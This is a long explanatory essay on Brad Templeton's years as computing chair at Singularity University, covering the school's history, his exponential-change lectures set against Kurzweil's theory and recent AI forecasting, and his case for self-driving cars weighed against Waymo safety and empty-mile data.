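# Brad Templeton's teaching on computing, self-driving cars and AI at Singularity University

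## Templeton's post at Singularity University

Brad Templeton is a Canadian software developer and internet entrepreneur who chaired the computing and networking track at Singularity University (SU), an unaccredited school in Silicon Valley that teaches about fast-changing technologies. Two earlier jobs largely explain the appointment. In 1989 he founded ClariNet, which delivered an electronic newspaper to subscribers over the internet and which he describes as the world's first dot-com. From early 2000 to 2010 he chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns and goes to court for free speech and privacy online. On stepping down, Templeton recalled that the staff had shrunk to a handful when the board elected him, and that budget and headcount more than tripled over the next ten years. At SU he drew on both jobs, teaching the internet as a business and as a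 civil-liberties problem.

### The school in 2009

The idea for SU came from Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation, which offers cash prizes for technical feats. He had already helped start the International Space University, a summer crash course in all aspects of space. According to Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp*, a report on SU's first summer, Diamandis read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and wanted to spread its message. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean the point, which he puts at about 2045, when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms human life. Diamandis approached Kurzweil in late 2007, and a founding conference took place in September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center, near Mountain View. Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009, and classes began that June.

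NASA played a smaller part in this than early accounts suggested. The agency leased SU space in its research park at Ames, and its first announcement (NASA, 2009) listed Pete Worden, the center's director, among the founders, as did the Los Angeles Times in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009). NASA later clarified that Worden had hosted the conference and that he and other staff had offered advice, but that no NASA employee helped to run the school or had a financial interest in it. Companies and wealthy individuals provided the start-up money. Corporate founders gave at least $250,000 each and "associate founders" at least $100,000, according to text from SU's website that a blogger copied in *Singularity University?* (2009). Google was a backer from the beginning.

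SU's main offering was the Graduate Studies Program (GSP), a summer course that ran for nine weeks in 2009 and ten in later years. Forty students from 13 countries were chosen from about 1,200 applicants for the first course. They paid $25,000 or held one of about two dozen scholarships. There were no tests, papers or degrees. The first third of the summer had ten hours of lectures a day on what SU calls exponential technologies, whose performance per dollar keeps doubling over roughly fixed periods. Students then specialized, and in the last third they worked in teams on a project. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported at the launch that SU hoped to enroll 120 people the following year, but SU enrolled 80.

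SU divided its teaching into ten subject areas, or tracks, each with one or more chairs. The fullest list is in an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. Templeton chaired networks and computing systems with John Gage, for many years chief researcher at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil and Paul Saffo, a forecaster with a post at Stanford, chaired futures studies and forecasting. The other chairs were Neil Jacobstein and Raj Reddy (artificial intelligence and robotics), Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas (nanotechnology), Daniel Kraft and Michael McCullough (medicine), Raymond McCauley (biotechnology), Marc Goodman (law and ethics), Eric Ries (entrepreneurship), Gregg Maryniak (energy) and the former astronaut Dan Barry (space). The Wikipedia page cites a newspaper article from August 2012, so it is poor evidence of who held which chair in the first summer.

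### What a track chair did

SU had no resident professors, and its chairs and their advisers all worked part-time, according to Hagel and Brown's Fortune article *When the professor works at Google* (2013). SU chose them as much to curate as to teach. A chair was supposed to know who was doing new work in the field, bring those people in to lecture, and drop material as it aged. By 2013 SU had 12 tracks and 160 guest lecturers a year, 40% of whom changed from one year to the next, and some tracks replaced as much as 85% of their curriculum annually. Hagel and Brown write as admirers and give no source for these figures, which probably came from the school. Templeton's own practice fits their description. He notes in *Brad Templeton's Talks*, a catalogue of his lectures, that he often had a guest from the chip industry cover Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a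 chip doubles about every two years.

The best first-hand account of the job is Templeton's early 2015 blog post *Singularity University summer GSP now free*, in which he was looking for students and speakers. He called the summer program the most rewarding part of the work. By then it took 80 students, typically from more than 30 countries, with only 10 to 15% from North America. They ranged in age from their early twenties to their late fifties and had backgrounds in technology, business, design and art. They spent five weeks hearing lectures on trends in a dozen fields, and the other five forming teams and trying to launch projects with "the potential to help a billion people in 10 years."

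The target of helping a billion people dated from the first summer, and there is some reason for skepticism about it. In slides from about 2012, Salim Ismail, SU's first executive director, counted four startups from the 2009 projects, ten from 2010 and eleven from 2011. One of them, the car-sharing service Getaround, won a prominent startup competition. But the number of companies founded doesn't show how many people they helped, and students only had to show that their projects had the potential to meet the target.

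Templeton had three criteria for speakers. He wanted the expertise to give a cutting-edge talk ("why do we start listening to you?") and the skill to hold a room ("why do we keep listening to you?"). Between equally good candidates, he would look for women and members of minorities, to offset an imbalance that he said SU shared with the rest of Silicon Valley. His ideal was a teacher who could handle many topics in front of very bright people who were often not engineers. The courses were therefore broad introductions for people outside the field, and a computer scientist would have found much of the computing track familiar.

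During the rest of the year, SU ran shorter programs, lasting from a couple of days to a week, mostly for corporate audiences, entrepreneurs and investors. About half took place in Silicon Valley and the others around the world. Templeton found this schedule sometimes rewarding and sometimes draining. Just before the 2013 GSP opened, Templeton (2013) wrote in *Off to "Driverless Car Summit" and speaking to SV Autonomous Vehicle meetup*, "SU consumes much of my summer!"

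Templeton's 2015 post announced that a Google scholarship fund would let everyone SU admitted to the program attend free from that year. A place in the 2014 program had cost almost $30,000, including room and board, and most scholarships had gone to the winners of sponsored contests in particular countries or regions. Ismail's slides describe one such contest, which asked entrants to come up with an idea that would affect a million people within five years and to start carrying it out. Templeton thought the price was a big problem because it limited who could come. A year later, Templeton's *Deadlines approaching for Singularity U summer program and accelerator* put the split at about 50 places funded by Google and 30 for contest winners. By then, SU had renamed the course the Global Solutions Program.

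### From summer school to company

Free places for students left the summer course dependent on one sponsor, while the executive programs covered their own costs. They had charged far more per day for years. The archived Wikipedia page lists fees of $15,000 for a ten-day executive program, or $1,500 a day, and $25,000 for the ten-week GSP, or about $360 a day.

Singularity University also changed from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. It still described itself as a private nonprofit in October 2011, when it named Rob Nail, one of its associate founders, as chief executive. In 2012, while planning the change, it gave itself the power to demand part ownership of software that students developed. Higher Ed Dive reported that some of the faculty thought the new rules would cripple the free exchange of knowledge that the school existed to promote. The new company, Singularity Education Group,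 dates from 2013 and kept the old name for its programs. It is a California benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. Singularity University says its income comes from partner and investor contributions and from memberships, programs and events.

In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that SU had lost Google's funding and shed 14 staff. Nail (2018), in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, replied that Google had reduced its support for the summer program but still backed SU, that SU had decided months earlier to postpone and redesign the program, and that many of the article's accusations concerned the old nonprofit. When Nail left in 2019 amid more staff cuts, a Bloomberg report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*, described an "extended decline" and allegations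 of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. In February 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that Covid-19 had spread among attendees at a mostly maskless conference in Santa Monica, which Diamandis led for part of the group.

For Templeton, the postponement probably mattered most. It took away the course he had valued more than the rest of his job and left him with the short programs for business audiences.

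### When the chair began, and whether it has ended

In *Welcome to Brad Ideas*, the introduction to his blog, Templeton calls himself "founding faculty (chair of computing)", and his EFF biography also lists him as founding faculty. This is accurate only if "founding" is used a little loosely. In July 2009, a few weeks into the first course, SU's website listed more than eighty faculty and advisers. The list included Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, Bob Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, and even administrative staff, but not Templeton or Gage. Diamandis wrote in the Huffington Post (2009) that Cerf lectured that summer on the internet's origins, so SU was already teaching computing before Templeton joined.

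The website may have been out of date, and Templeton may have spoken to the first class without being listed. But biographies usually date his chair to 2010, which fits the other evidence. He gave up the EFF chairmanship that year, announcing that he would look for new opportunities and promote "robotic transportation", but he did not mention SU. By about 2012, Ismail's slides listed him as the only chair for computing. Gage may have left by then, or the slides may have omitted him.

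The end is harder to fix. Templeton was certainly still chair in early 2016, when he said so on his blog. After that the biographies disagree, and none of them carries a date:

| Where the biography appears | Templeton's position at SU |
|---|---|
| Foresight Institute's *Brad Templeton* (a nanotechnology nonprofit of which he is a director) | "currently chair" |
| Singularity University, speaker page | "Founding faculty and Chair" |
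| Kinnernet Europe's *Brad Templeton* (a technology gathering) | "was chair" |

SU's own page doesn't settle the matter, because the school has been careless about such details. Ismail's slides, for example, still listed Templeton as chairman of the EFF well after he had handed over to a successor. The photograph on the Kinnernet page is in a folder dated May 2018, which weakly suggests that the past tense dates from about then. Templeton now uses the past tense for his SU lectures. But his catalogue still offers SU's standard introductory talk, and he has revised it since San Francisco's dispute with the driverless-taxi companies Cruise and Waymo, which came to a head in 2023. Neither he nor SU appears to have announced a departure. Most likely, his work at SU tapered off once the summer program stopped in 2018, and the title stayed in biographies that nobody updated.

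### What survives of the teaching

Most of the written record is advertising. SU's speaker page describes ten of Templeton's talks and workshops, including sessions on self-driving cars, Moore's law, computer security, privacy and Bitcoin. His own catalogue covers the same topics and many more. Templeton evidently supplied the text for both, since they share whole sentences and one description on SU's page switches to the first person ("I also have the ability to do general introductions"), so they should not be treated as independent sources.

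Such descriptions are good evidence of Templeton's topics and methods, but weaker evidence of what he told any particular audience, and he may not have given every talk he offered. We know from them that he had audiences act out a town meeting about surveillance cameras, with some people playing the police and others the mafia, and that he used dice to simulate how Bitcoin works. In the catalogue, he marks his lecture on the ethics of copying minds as outside the mainstream SU curriculum; he gave it at evening sessions and at Stanford. He also dates his talk on the future of humanity to 2019, after SU had postponed the summer program.

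The descriptions on SU's page also mostly address executives, managers and investors, and much less evidence remains of what the summer students heard. There were no tests or papers, so there is no student work to consult. Templeton's posts about the GSP, which he wrote partly to attract applicants, contain little about the content of his classes beyond a 2013 promise of "some fun lectures on robocars", his word for self-driving cars.

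Recordings are better evidence, and many are on YouTube and SU's site. In *Videos of Brad Templeton's Talks*, Templeton says he gave "hundreds of talks" for SU, at its general conferences and at others on medicine, finance and manufacturing. His count is plausible, since 200 talks over eight years would mean about one every two weeks, but there is no published list to check it against.

Many of the written reports of these talks come from SingularityHub, a technology news site that SU bought in 2012. Its writers were covering their own organization's faculty and had little reason to challenge Templeton, so their reports are much better evidence of what he told an audience on a given date than of whether he was right. His blog is the safest guide to his opinions because its posts are dated and in his own words, though he did not necessarily teach at SU every argument he made there.

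## Exponential change: Templeton's version and Kurzweil's

Every SU program opened with a lecture meant to break the audience's habit of linear thinking, according to Templeton's catalogue. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each period, and exponentially if it grows by the same factor. If chips do one unit of work per dollar and that amount doubles every two years, they will do 2⁵ = 32 units per dollar after ten years, or five doublings, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after twenty. An observer who saw only the first two years' gain of one unit, and expected the same gain every two years, would predict 6 units after ten years and 11 after twenty. Those predictions are too low by factors of about 5 and 93.

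At the two-year mark, though, the two forecasts agree exactly. Diamandis blamed the mistake on biology, telling an SU audience in 2013, "Your brain is programmed to be linear" (Huffington Post, 2015). Kurzweil (2005) explains it more simply in *The Singularity Is Near*, noting that any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He describes a lake whose lily pads double every few days. When they cover just under 1% of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, they have covered the lake and killed the fish.

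### What other industries could learn from computing

Templeton treats Moore's law as the model for all exponential revolutions, and as the one that drives the others. Computer and internet companies have worked under it for over fifty years. Their products go out of date in about two years and their prices halve almost as fast, and the survivors learned to plan for that. Software is coming to decide which companies win in other industries too, including old manufacturing and resource industries. Templeton argues that companies there will therefore face the same conditions and should adopt the same habits. Singularity University lists open systems, leadership by founders and acting like a startup among these habits.

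According to SU's description, many technology companies died while others became the most successful organizations in the world. The companies that died had faced the same falling prices, and presumably some of them were also run by their founders. Finding out which habits helped would require comparing the two groups, and neither description of the talk mentions such a comparison.

A separate session of 15 to 40 minutes covered Moore's law. It began with the first microprocessors and went through the successive methods of making chips smaller, faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient. It also covered the change from software that does one thing at a time to software that does many in parallel, and ideas for keeping Moore's law going.

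Moore's law began as a guess from four real data points, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *The End of Moore's Law*. Gordon Moore ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild when he published his forecast in 1965. His data were chips with 8 components in 1962, 16 in 1963, 32 in 1964 and 64 in 1965. He correctly predicted that the number would double every year for another ten years. The doubling period then stretched to two years or a little longer. Components could keep shrinking because a digital circuit only has to tell yes from no. Brooks compares this to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. If you halve the pile, the answer is still yes. Each doubling required components 71% as long and as wide as before. Over 25 doublings, equipment about 5,800 times more precise would fit 33 million times as many components into the same area.

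Brooks also notes that because everyone knew the schedule, a company designing a computer a couple of years ahead could work out how much memory would fit on the board, how fast the processor would run and what the disk would cost. The industry coped with rapid change partly because the change was predictable. This bears on Templeton's lesson because a mining company that adopts a startup's habits does not also gain that predictability.

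In the companion workshop, participants split into groups to apply the lesson. Each group compared its members' businesses and picked the one that looked hardest to turn into a software company. With help from SU's faculty and staff, the group drew up steps for transforming it, then presented the problem and its main recommendations to the room. Choosing the hardest case was sensible, since an easy one would have taught them little. But a plan that seems sound after an afternoon of discussion among executives can still fail in the business.

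### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil claims far more than this. His theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) covers all evolution, biological and technological. Each stage yields better methods, which produce the next stage, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Any one technique, or "paradigm", eventually exhausts its potential, but a new one then takes over and the growth continues.

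Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, plotted by speed per $1,000. The machines span five paradigms: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 but expected computing to keep improving.

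He then extends the pattern to technology as a whole. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, he reckons, the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is nearer 15,000, but the difference hardly matters for his argument. A bigger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress", so it is hard to see how anyone could check whether the rate doubled between 2000 and 2010.

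The singularity is where he thinks this leads: a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth would remain finite, but to people without enhanced brains it would look like a rupture in history. His date of about 2045 rests on an estimate of hardware, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it:

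1. By the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing.
2. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new machines perform at least 10²⁶ computations per second. Kurzweil puts all living human brains together at about the same figure.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

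AI Impacts sees no clear reason why the upheaval should wait for the factor of a billion, since machines would match all human brains a decade earlier. Kurzweil also accepts that the hardware is useless without the right software. He expects brain research to supply it, but he doesn't compare the pace of that research with that of hardware, so the software might well come late.

Templeton's business lesson depends on very little of Kurzweil's theory, and would hold even if Kurzweil were wrong about evolution, brains and 2045. A manager with a ten-year plan has to believe that computing will keep getting cheaper for ten years, that software will matter more in the manager's industry, and that habits from one industry will work in another. Kurzweil's theory supports the first belief but not the last.

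Templeton's version, however, depends more on chips than Kurzweil's does. Kurzweil says that his law does not depend on Moore's law, because he thinks technology speeds up by its nature. Templeton argues that chips drive the other revolutions, so his argument would weaken first if chips stopped improving and nothing replaced them.

### "Not really about the singularity"

Templeton kept some distance from the word "singularity" in the school's name. When he was asked about SU after his opening keynote at the NEXT14 conference in 2014, he answered that it wasn't really about the singularity and wasn't really a university, according to a liveblog of the session. He added that many people had written about artificial intelligence that improves itself, but SU was interested in the lead-up, when technology changes so fast that people have trouble keeping up. The liveblogger was paraphrasing quickly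 and warned of errors, but Templeton made the same remark about the name a year later in his own post, *Singularity University summer GSP now free*.

The pseudonymous enthusiast Singularity Utopia (2013), in *Singularity Defined and Refined*, complained that SU had weakened the word "singularity" by reducing it to "dramatic technological change". On that definition, people could look at an iPhone and conclude that the singularity had already happened. The writer favoured an eccentric definition in which limitless intelligence creates utopia. The complaint does not apply to Templeton, who kept the word's strong meaning and said that SU taught something else.

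Still, the term "singularity" is ambiguous, partly because of Kurzweil. Templeton's distinction holds if the singularity means machines that redesign themselves, since the years before it are then a separate subject. But under Kurzweil's definition, which is extremely rapid change, those years are an earlier part of the same curve, so SU was about the singularity.

### Where extrapolation can fail

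Exponential progress in one component need not produce exponential progress in the whole product. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, of which $200 is for electronics. If electronics become 32 times cheaper in ten years, that part costs $6.25 and the machine still costs $806. Another ten years of the same progress would save only $6 more. The same arithmetic applies to Templeton's claim that computers put cars on the Moore's law curve, because most of a car isn't a computer.

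Templeton acknowledged the problem in a short video, Big Think's *Brad Templeton on low tech batteries*, complaining that archaic ways of storing power hold our gadgets back. Brooks notes that Moore made a similar point in 1965. Storing a given amount of energy takes a certain number of atoms, so engineers can't keep halving the size of a battery as they did with the transistor. Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology* uses this to criticize Kurzweil, objecting that he seems to imagine progress like the transistor's in every field, including medical research, where the problems are different.

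Trends also flatten. Brooks considers Moore's law finished after fifty years, comparing it to a pile of sand that has been halved until one grain is left. Kurzweil had predicted this, so it doesn't refute him, but his theory then requires another technology to take over. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing. Graphics chips, which video games paid for and AI later ran on, were a much less exotic way to continue the growth in computing power.

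The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more historical objection in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post from about 2008. He granted that Kurzweil knew every exponential eventually levels off, but doubted that the trends would continue almost undisturbed until they reached physical limits. Kurzweil saw steady progress with occasional setbacks, whereas Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed. He thought progress in transport and energy had slowed. On AI, he argued from his own field, where researchers can state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how far off the answer is. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away.

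The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was a long way off. Yudkowsky also thought Moore's law was worthless for predicting when AI would arrive, so he was not defending Kurzweil.

### The forecasts that were too slow

Recent AI progress is evidence against Aaronson's 2008 view. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved such a problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, with important contributions from human mathematicians. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath,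 a test of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

One of Todd's explanations could have come from SU's opening lecture. He had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

Some forecasters did well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions were close on most tests, including 40% on FrontierMath against an actual 40.7%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 points too low. The shorter horizon may explain part of the difference from Todd's results, since a wrong growth rate produces a smaller error over one year than over several.

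Aaronson has since changed his mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in September that the singularity "has already started", though very unevenly. He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He concluded that if he had seen the past few weeks' news twenty years earlier, it would have looked to him like the beginning of a singularity. He also said that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong.

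His later posts strengthened the case. In October, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) described 372 mathematical results from OpenAI, including a method of multiplying large numbers that broke a barrier dating from the 1960s. On November 20, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had proved a generalized form of that hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of machine-checkable code. Four days later, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had released two proofs of a conjecture from the 1970s on the same day.

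This is good evidence for SU's basic warning that people, including experts, underestimate fast change, but weaker evidence for the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil expected the software of intelligence to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but today's models learned mostly from text. A run of mathematical proofs also doesn't rebut Aaronson's old point about transport and energy.

Todd also found no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. That is awkward for Templeton, who promised in his introductory talk to explain how exponential change is "rewriting the world and every industry". Most businesses have seen much less disruption by now than a manager would have expected from the test scores alone.

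### Virtual travel by 2026

The ten years Templeton gave one of his own forecasts are now up. He told the NZ Herald, ahead of an SU conference in Christchurch, that in a decade virtual reality would offer something "very similar to being there and taking in the beauty of a mountain." The interview appears to date from 2016, since it mentions that year's fatal Tesla crash.

He didn't define "very similar", so this forecast can't be scored the way Todd scored the ones about AI. He may not have been far off if he meant only the view, because screens and graphics chips improve quickly, but he was wrong if he meant the whole experience of being on the mountain. A headset doesn't reproduce thin air, cold wind or tired legs, and the improvements in chips that Moore's law describes don't change that.

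His prediction about business travel was more accurate. In the same interview he said virtual conferencing, though still primitive, was becoming a substitute for long trips, and he expected a lot less travel as a result. Remote meetings became routine when the pandemic came four years later, though people used ordinary video calls rather than the telepresence robots the article describes.

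## The case for self-driving cars

In his most popular talk, on robocars, Templeton applied SU's exponential argument to a large physical product. He gave versions of it at the NEXT14 conference in 2014, at SU's Summit Europe the same year and at its Global Summit in 2016. The NEXT14 liveblog has notes outlining the talk. He was still making most of the same points on the podcast *Best Case Scenarios* in September 2025.

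He had a stake in the subject. RNZ's *Are you ready for self-driving cars?* (2016), a New Zealand radio interview, introduced him as having spent two years advising Google's self-driving car team, which later became the robotaxi company Waymo. Templeton's *Speaking on Robocars* adds that he was on the early team of Starship, which makes sidewalk delivery robots, and that he advised the chief executives of Cruise and Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, when they were starting out. Singularity University also calls him an investor in mobility companies, including makers of delivery robots, shuttles and mini-cars. Both pages list these ties as qualifications, and they are, since he knew the engineers. But one of the talk's conclusions was that cities will need mini-cars, and an investor in mini-cars benefits if an audience of executives believes that.

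### From bad drivers to different cities

Templeton's argument starts with how badly people drive. He told the NEXT14 audience that 1.2 million people die on the roads each year and that drinking causes 40% of road deaths. Computers don't get drunk or distracted. Americans also spend 50 billion hours a year driving, which he later compared with the 240 billion hours they spend at work.

His death toll was close to the World Health Organization's estimate of 1.19 million for 2021, though the 1.5 million he gave on the podcast was too high. His figure for drinking was less accurate, since crashes with a legally drunk driver account for closer to 30% of US road deaths. His own comparison with Germany is more awkward for his argument. He put the German death rate at about 65% of the American one, presumably per mile driven. If Americans could match it, they would cut their road deaths by about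 a third without robocars. Robocars might still be the easier way to achieve that reduction, because they don't require millions of drivers to change their habits.

A self-driving car can come when called, so people no longer have to choose one car for everything. Templeton gives the example of a buyer who drives an SUV all year because they ski once a year. He estimates that 80% of trips are people traveling across town alone. He would make half of a robotaxi fleet one-person cars, half as wide as ordinary ones and much cheaper to build. They would be electric, since they could drive themselves to a charger at times that would be inconvenient for a human driver. At NEXT14 he said such a car would be greener than public transit. On the podcast he put the cost of owning a car at about 60 cents a mile and of an Uber at $2.50 to $3, and he expected robotaxis eventually to cost less than either.

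Cities would change last, needing fewer parking lots if cars didn't sit waiting for their owners. Small robots could deliver almost anything within about half an hour, which would change shops and manufacturing. SU's page advertising the talk exaggerates when it says ground transportation "eats 60% of our cities". On the podcast, Templeton gave 60% as the share of land in some cities, with Houston as the worst case.

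The safety argument requires only that the car drive well, but the argument for a greener city also requires small vehicles and few empty miles. So far there are neither. Waymo uses ordinary-sized cars, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that 47.9% of its California miles from July to September had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. At that rate a car drives 1.92 miles for every mile it carries someone, so a ride can cost 60 cents a mile only if the car costs about 31 cents a mile to run. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may simply have grown faster than demand. Templeton, in *Robocars*, defends empty driving because the car is probably on its way to pick somebody up. That is a fair reply to people who would otherwise need a parking space, but the empty miles still use energy and road space.

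### Robots and drunk drivers

Templeton said at NEXT14 that people don't like being killed by robots: "They prefer being killed by drunks." At SU, he illustrated this double standard with robocars that are only 20% safer than human drivers. If they replaced every car in the world, they would prevent 240,000 of the 1.2 million road deaths each year. SingularityHub's report calls these 240,000 accidents, but the figure must refer to deaths, since most accidents kill nobody. The other 960,000 people would still die, now in crashes involving robocars, and the public might not accept this.

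The figure of 240,000 lives also applies only once robocars have replaced the whole fleet. Templeton reckons that cars last about 20 years, so if every new car were a robocar, about 5% of the fleet would change each year. The first year's saving would be nearer 12,000 lives.

There are some good reasons to hold self-driving cars to a higher standard. A drunk driver endangers the people near one car, but a fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet on the same day. Cruise's collapse shows how hard it is to separate prejudice from reasonable distrust. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the victim for tens of feet. General Motors suspended the service and later closed it. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems, including this one, so the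 closure may reflect reasonable distrust as well as Templeton's double standard.

Templeton's other safety argument was against cars that drive themselves until they run into trouble and then hand control back to a human. The better such a car drives, the less its owner watches the road. At 65 miles an hour, a driver who takes five seconds to look up and understand the situation travels nearly 500 feet in that time. Drivers also lose skill without practice. When someone at NEXT14 asked about the joy of driving, Templeton wondered whether we would trust people to drive if they seldom did it. So a carmaker should not treat the passenger as a backup.

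Waymo's cars don't rely on a passenger to take over, but they do send questions to remote staff, usually with time to stop and wait for an answer. This is much safer than waking a passenger at 65 miles an hour, though a stopped car can block a street. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from staff. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

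The crash record so far is much better than in the 20% example. Waymo reports 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers would have had. Waymo chose the method for this comparison, but outside research has also found a large improvement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

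The comparison between robotaxis and human drivers has weak points. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for human drivers are easy to get, while the equivalent data for robotaxis are much harder to sort through. Austin was an exception to Waymo's good results (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026). Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so its figures are of little use for judging safety on freeways. The average human driver is also a low standard for many riders. Templeton guesses that about a third of people never have a crash.

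Deaths are even harder to compare. Templeton's figures of 44,000 US road deaths and 3 trillion miles driven a year imply about four deaths for every 270 million miles of human driving, which is Waymo's total distance. That is too few to measure an improvement reliably. Even 5.5 billion miles, about 20 times Waymo's total, would barely be enough to show that a fleet is 20% safer. Human drivers would kill about 80 people over that distance and the fleet would kill 64, a difference of 16, but chance alone typically shifts such a count by about eight in either direction. A bigger improvement would show up sooner, and injury crashes are common enough that the evidence on them is already strong.

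### "On Moore's Law curve"

Templeton said at NEXT14 that the computer could become the most important thing in the car, and that this "puts the car on Moore's Law curve." He was right about some parts. Chips and sensors get cheaper with volume, and software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Designers can also leave out whatever serves only the driver, such as pedals and tilting mirrors. Templeton accepted that robotaxis cost much more to build than normal cars for now, but he doesn't take this as a sign that they will stay expensive, because his first hard drive, as he recalled on the podcast, cost $3,000 and held 10 megabytes.

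But faster chips don't reduce the billions of miles it takes to prove that a car is safe, and they may not remove the need for human help. Brooks thinks that whether robotaxis make money will depend on how often humans have to intervene. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Two quarters is a short time, but if the rate stays flat, Waymo will need more staff time as its cars drive more miles.

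Companies also have to build or buy their fleets, which they can't download like software. *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving vehicles over the coming years. Deployment also depends on how quickly regulators act. The technology writer Karl Bode reports that Zoox got a federal exemption from US vehicle standards in the summer of 2026, while the safety regulator was investigating whether Tesla had skipped the process for its two-seat Cybercab.

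The economist John Quiggin (2021), in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, described making a similar mistake. He had long contrasted radical progress in computing with stagnation in transport, until successful trials of driverless cars in the desert persuaded him that computing had changed transport too. By 2021 he thought that conclusion had been "massively premature". His retraction now seems too harsh on the technology, but his original contrast still explains much of why driverless cars have spread so slowly.

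Templeton has moved some way towards this view. At NEXT14 he said the change would be "surprisingly fast". On the podcast he still expected some such surprises, recalling that analysts kept forecasting roughly linear growth in cell phones while the number doubled every year. But he also pointed to the billion cars already on the road and the work of setting up in each new city. Uber needed 16 years to reach 10,000 cities with little more than an app, and a robotaxi company also has to supply the cars. According to a language model's summary on his blog of a late 2026 article on Tesla, safe systems show diminishing returns as they approach superhuman safety, which would mean that safety doesn't follow Moore's law.

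### What could go wrong, and the town hall

Templeton told the NEXT14 audience about several downsides of self-driving cars. People might hardly walk any more, and cities might sprawl as people put up with longer trips. Hackers were a real danger, and the police might order a car to deliver its passenger to them.

Sprawl follows from his own argument, because cheap, comfortable travel encourages people to travel more. On the podcast he imagined going to bed in a car and waking up at Lake Tahoe, four hours from his home. He expected people to travel more miles but thought software could prevent traffic jams. If a road can take 3,000 cars an hour and 4,000 drivers want to use it, an app would send the other 1,000 by another route or get them to share a car or take a bus. He admitted that nobody had built such a system. Even if it relieved congestion, it could add to sprawl, because reliable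 travel times would make a distant house more attractive.

SU paired the talk with a workshop set in a town where robocars were arriving. The town was in conflict over one issue, which Templeton changed to suit the news. Groups played the tech companies, carmakers, police, unions, taxi companies, disabled people and the homeless. Each group worked out a position to present at a "town hall" meeting, and then everyone saw the outcome.

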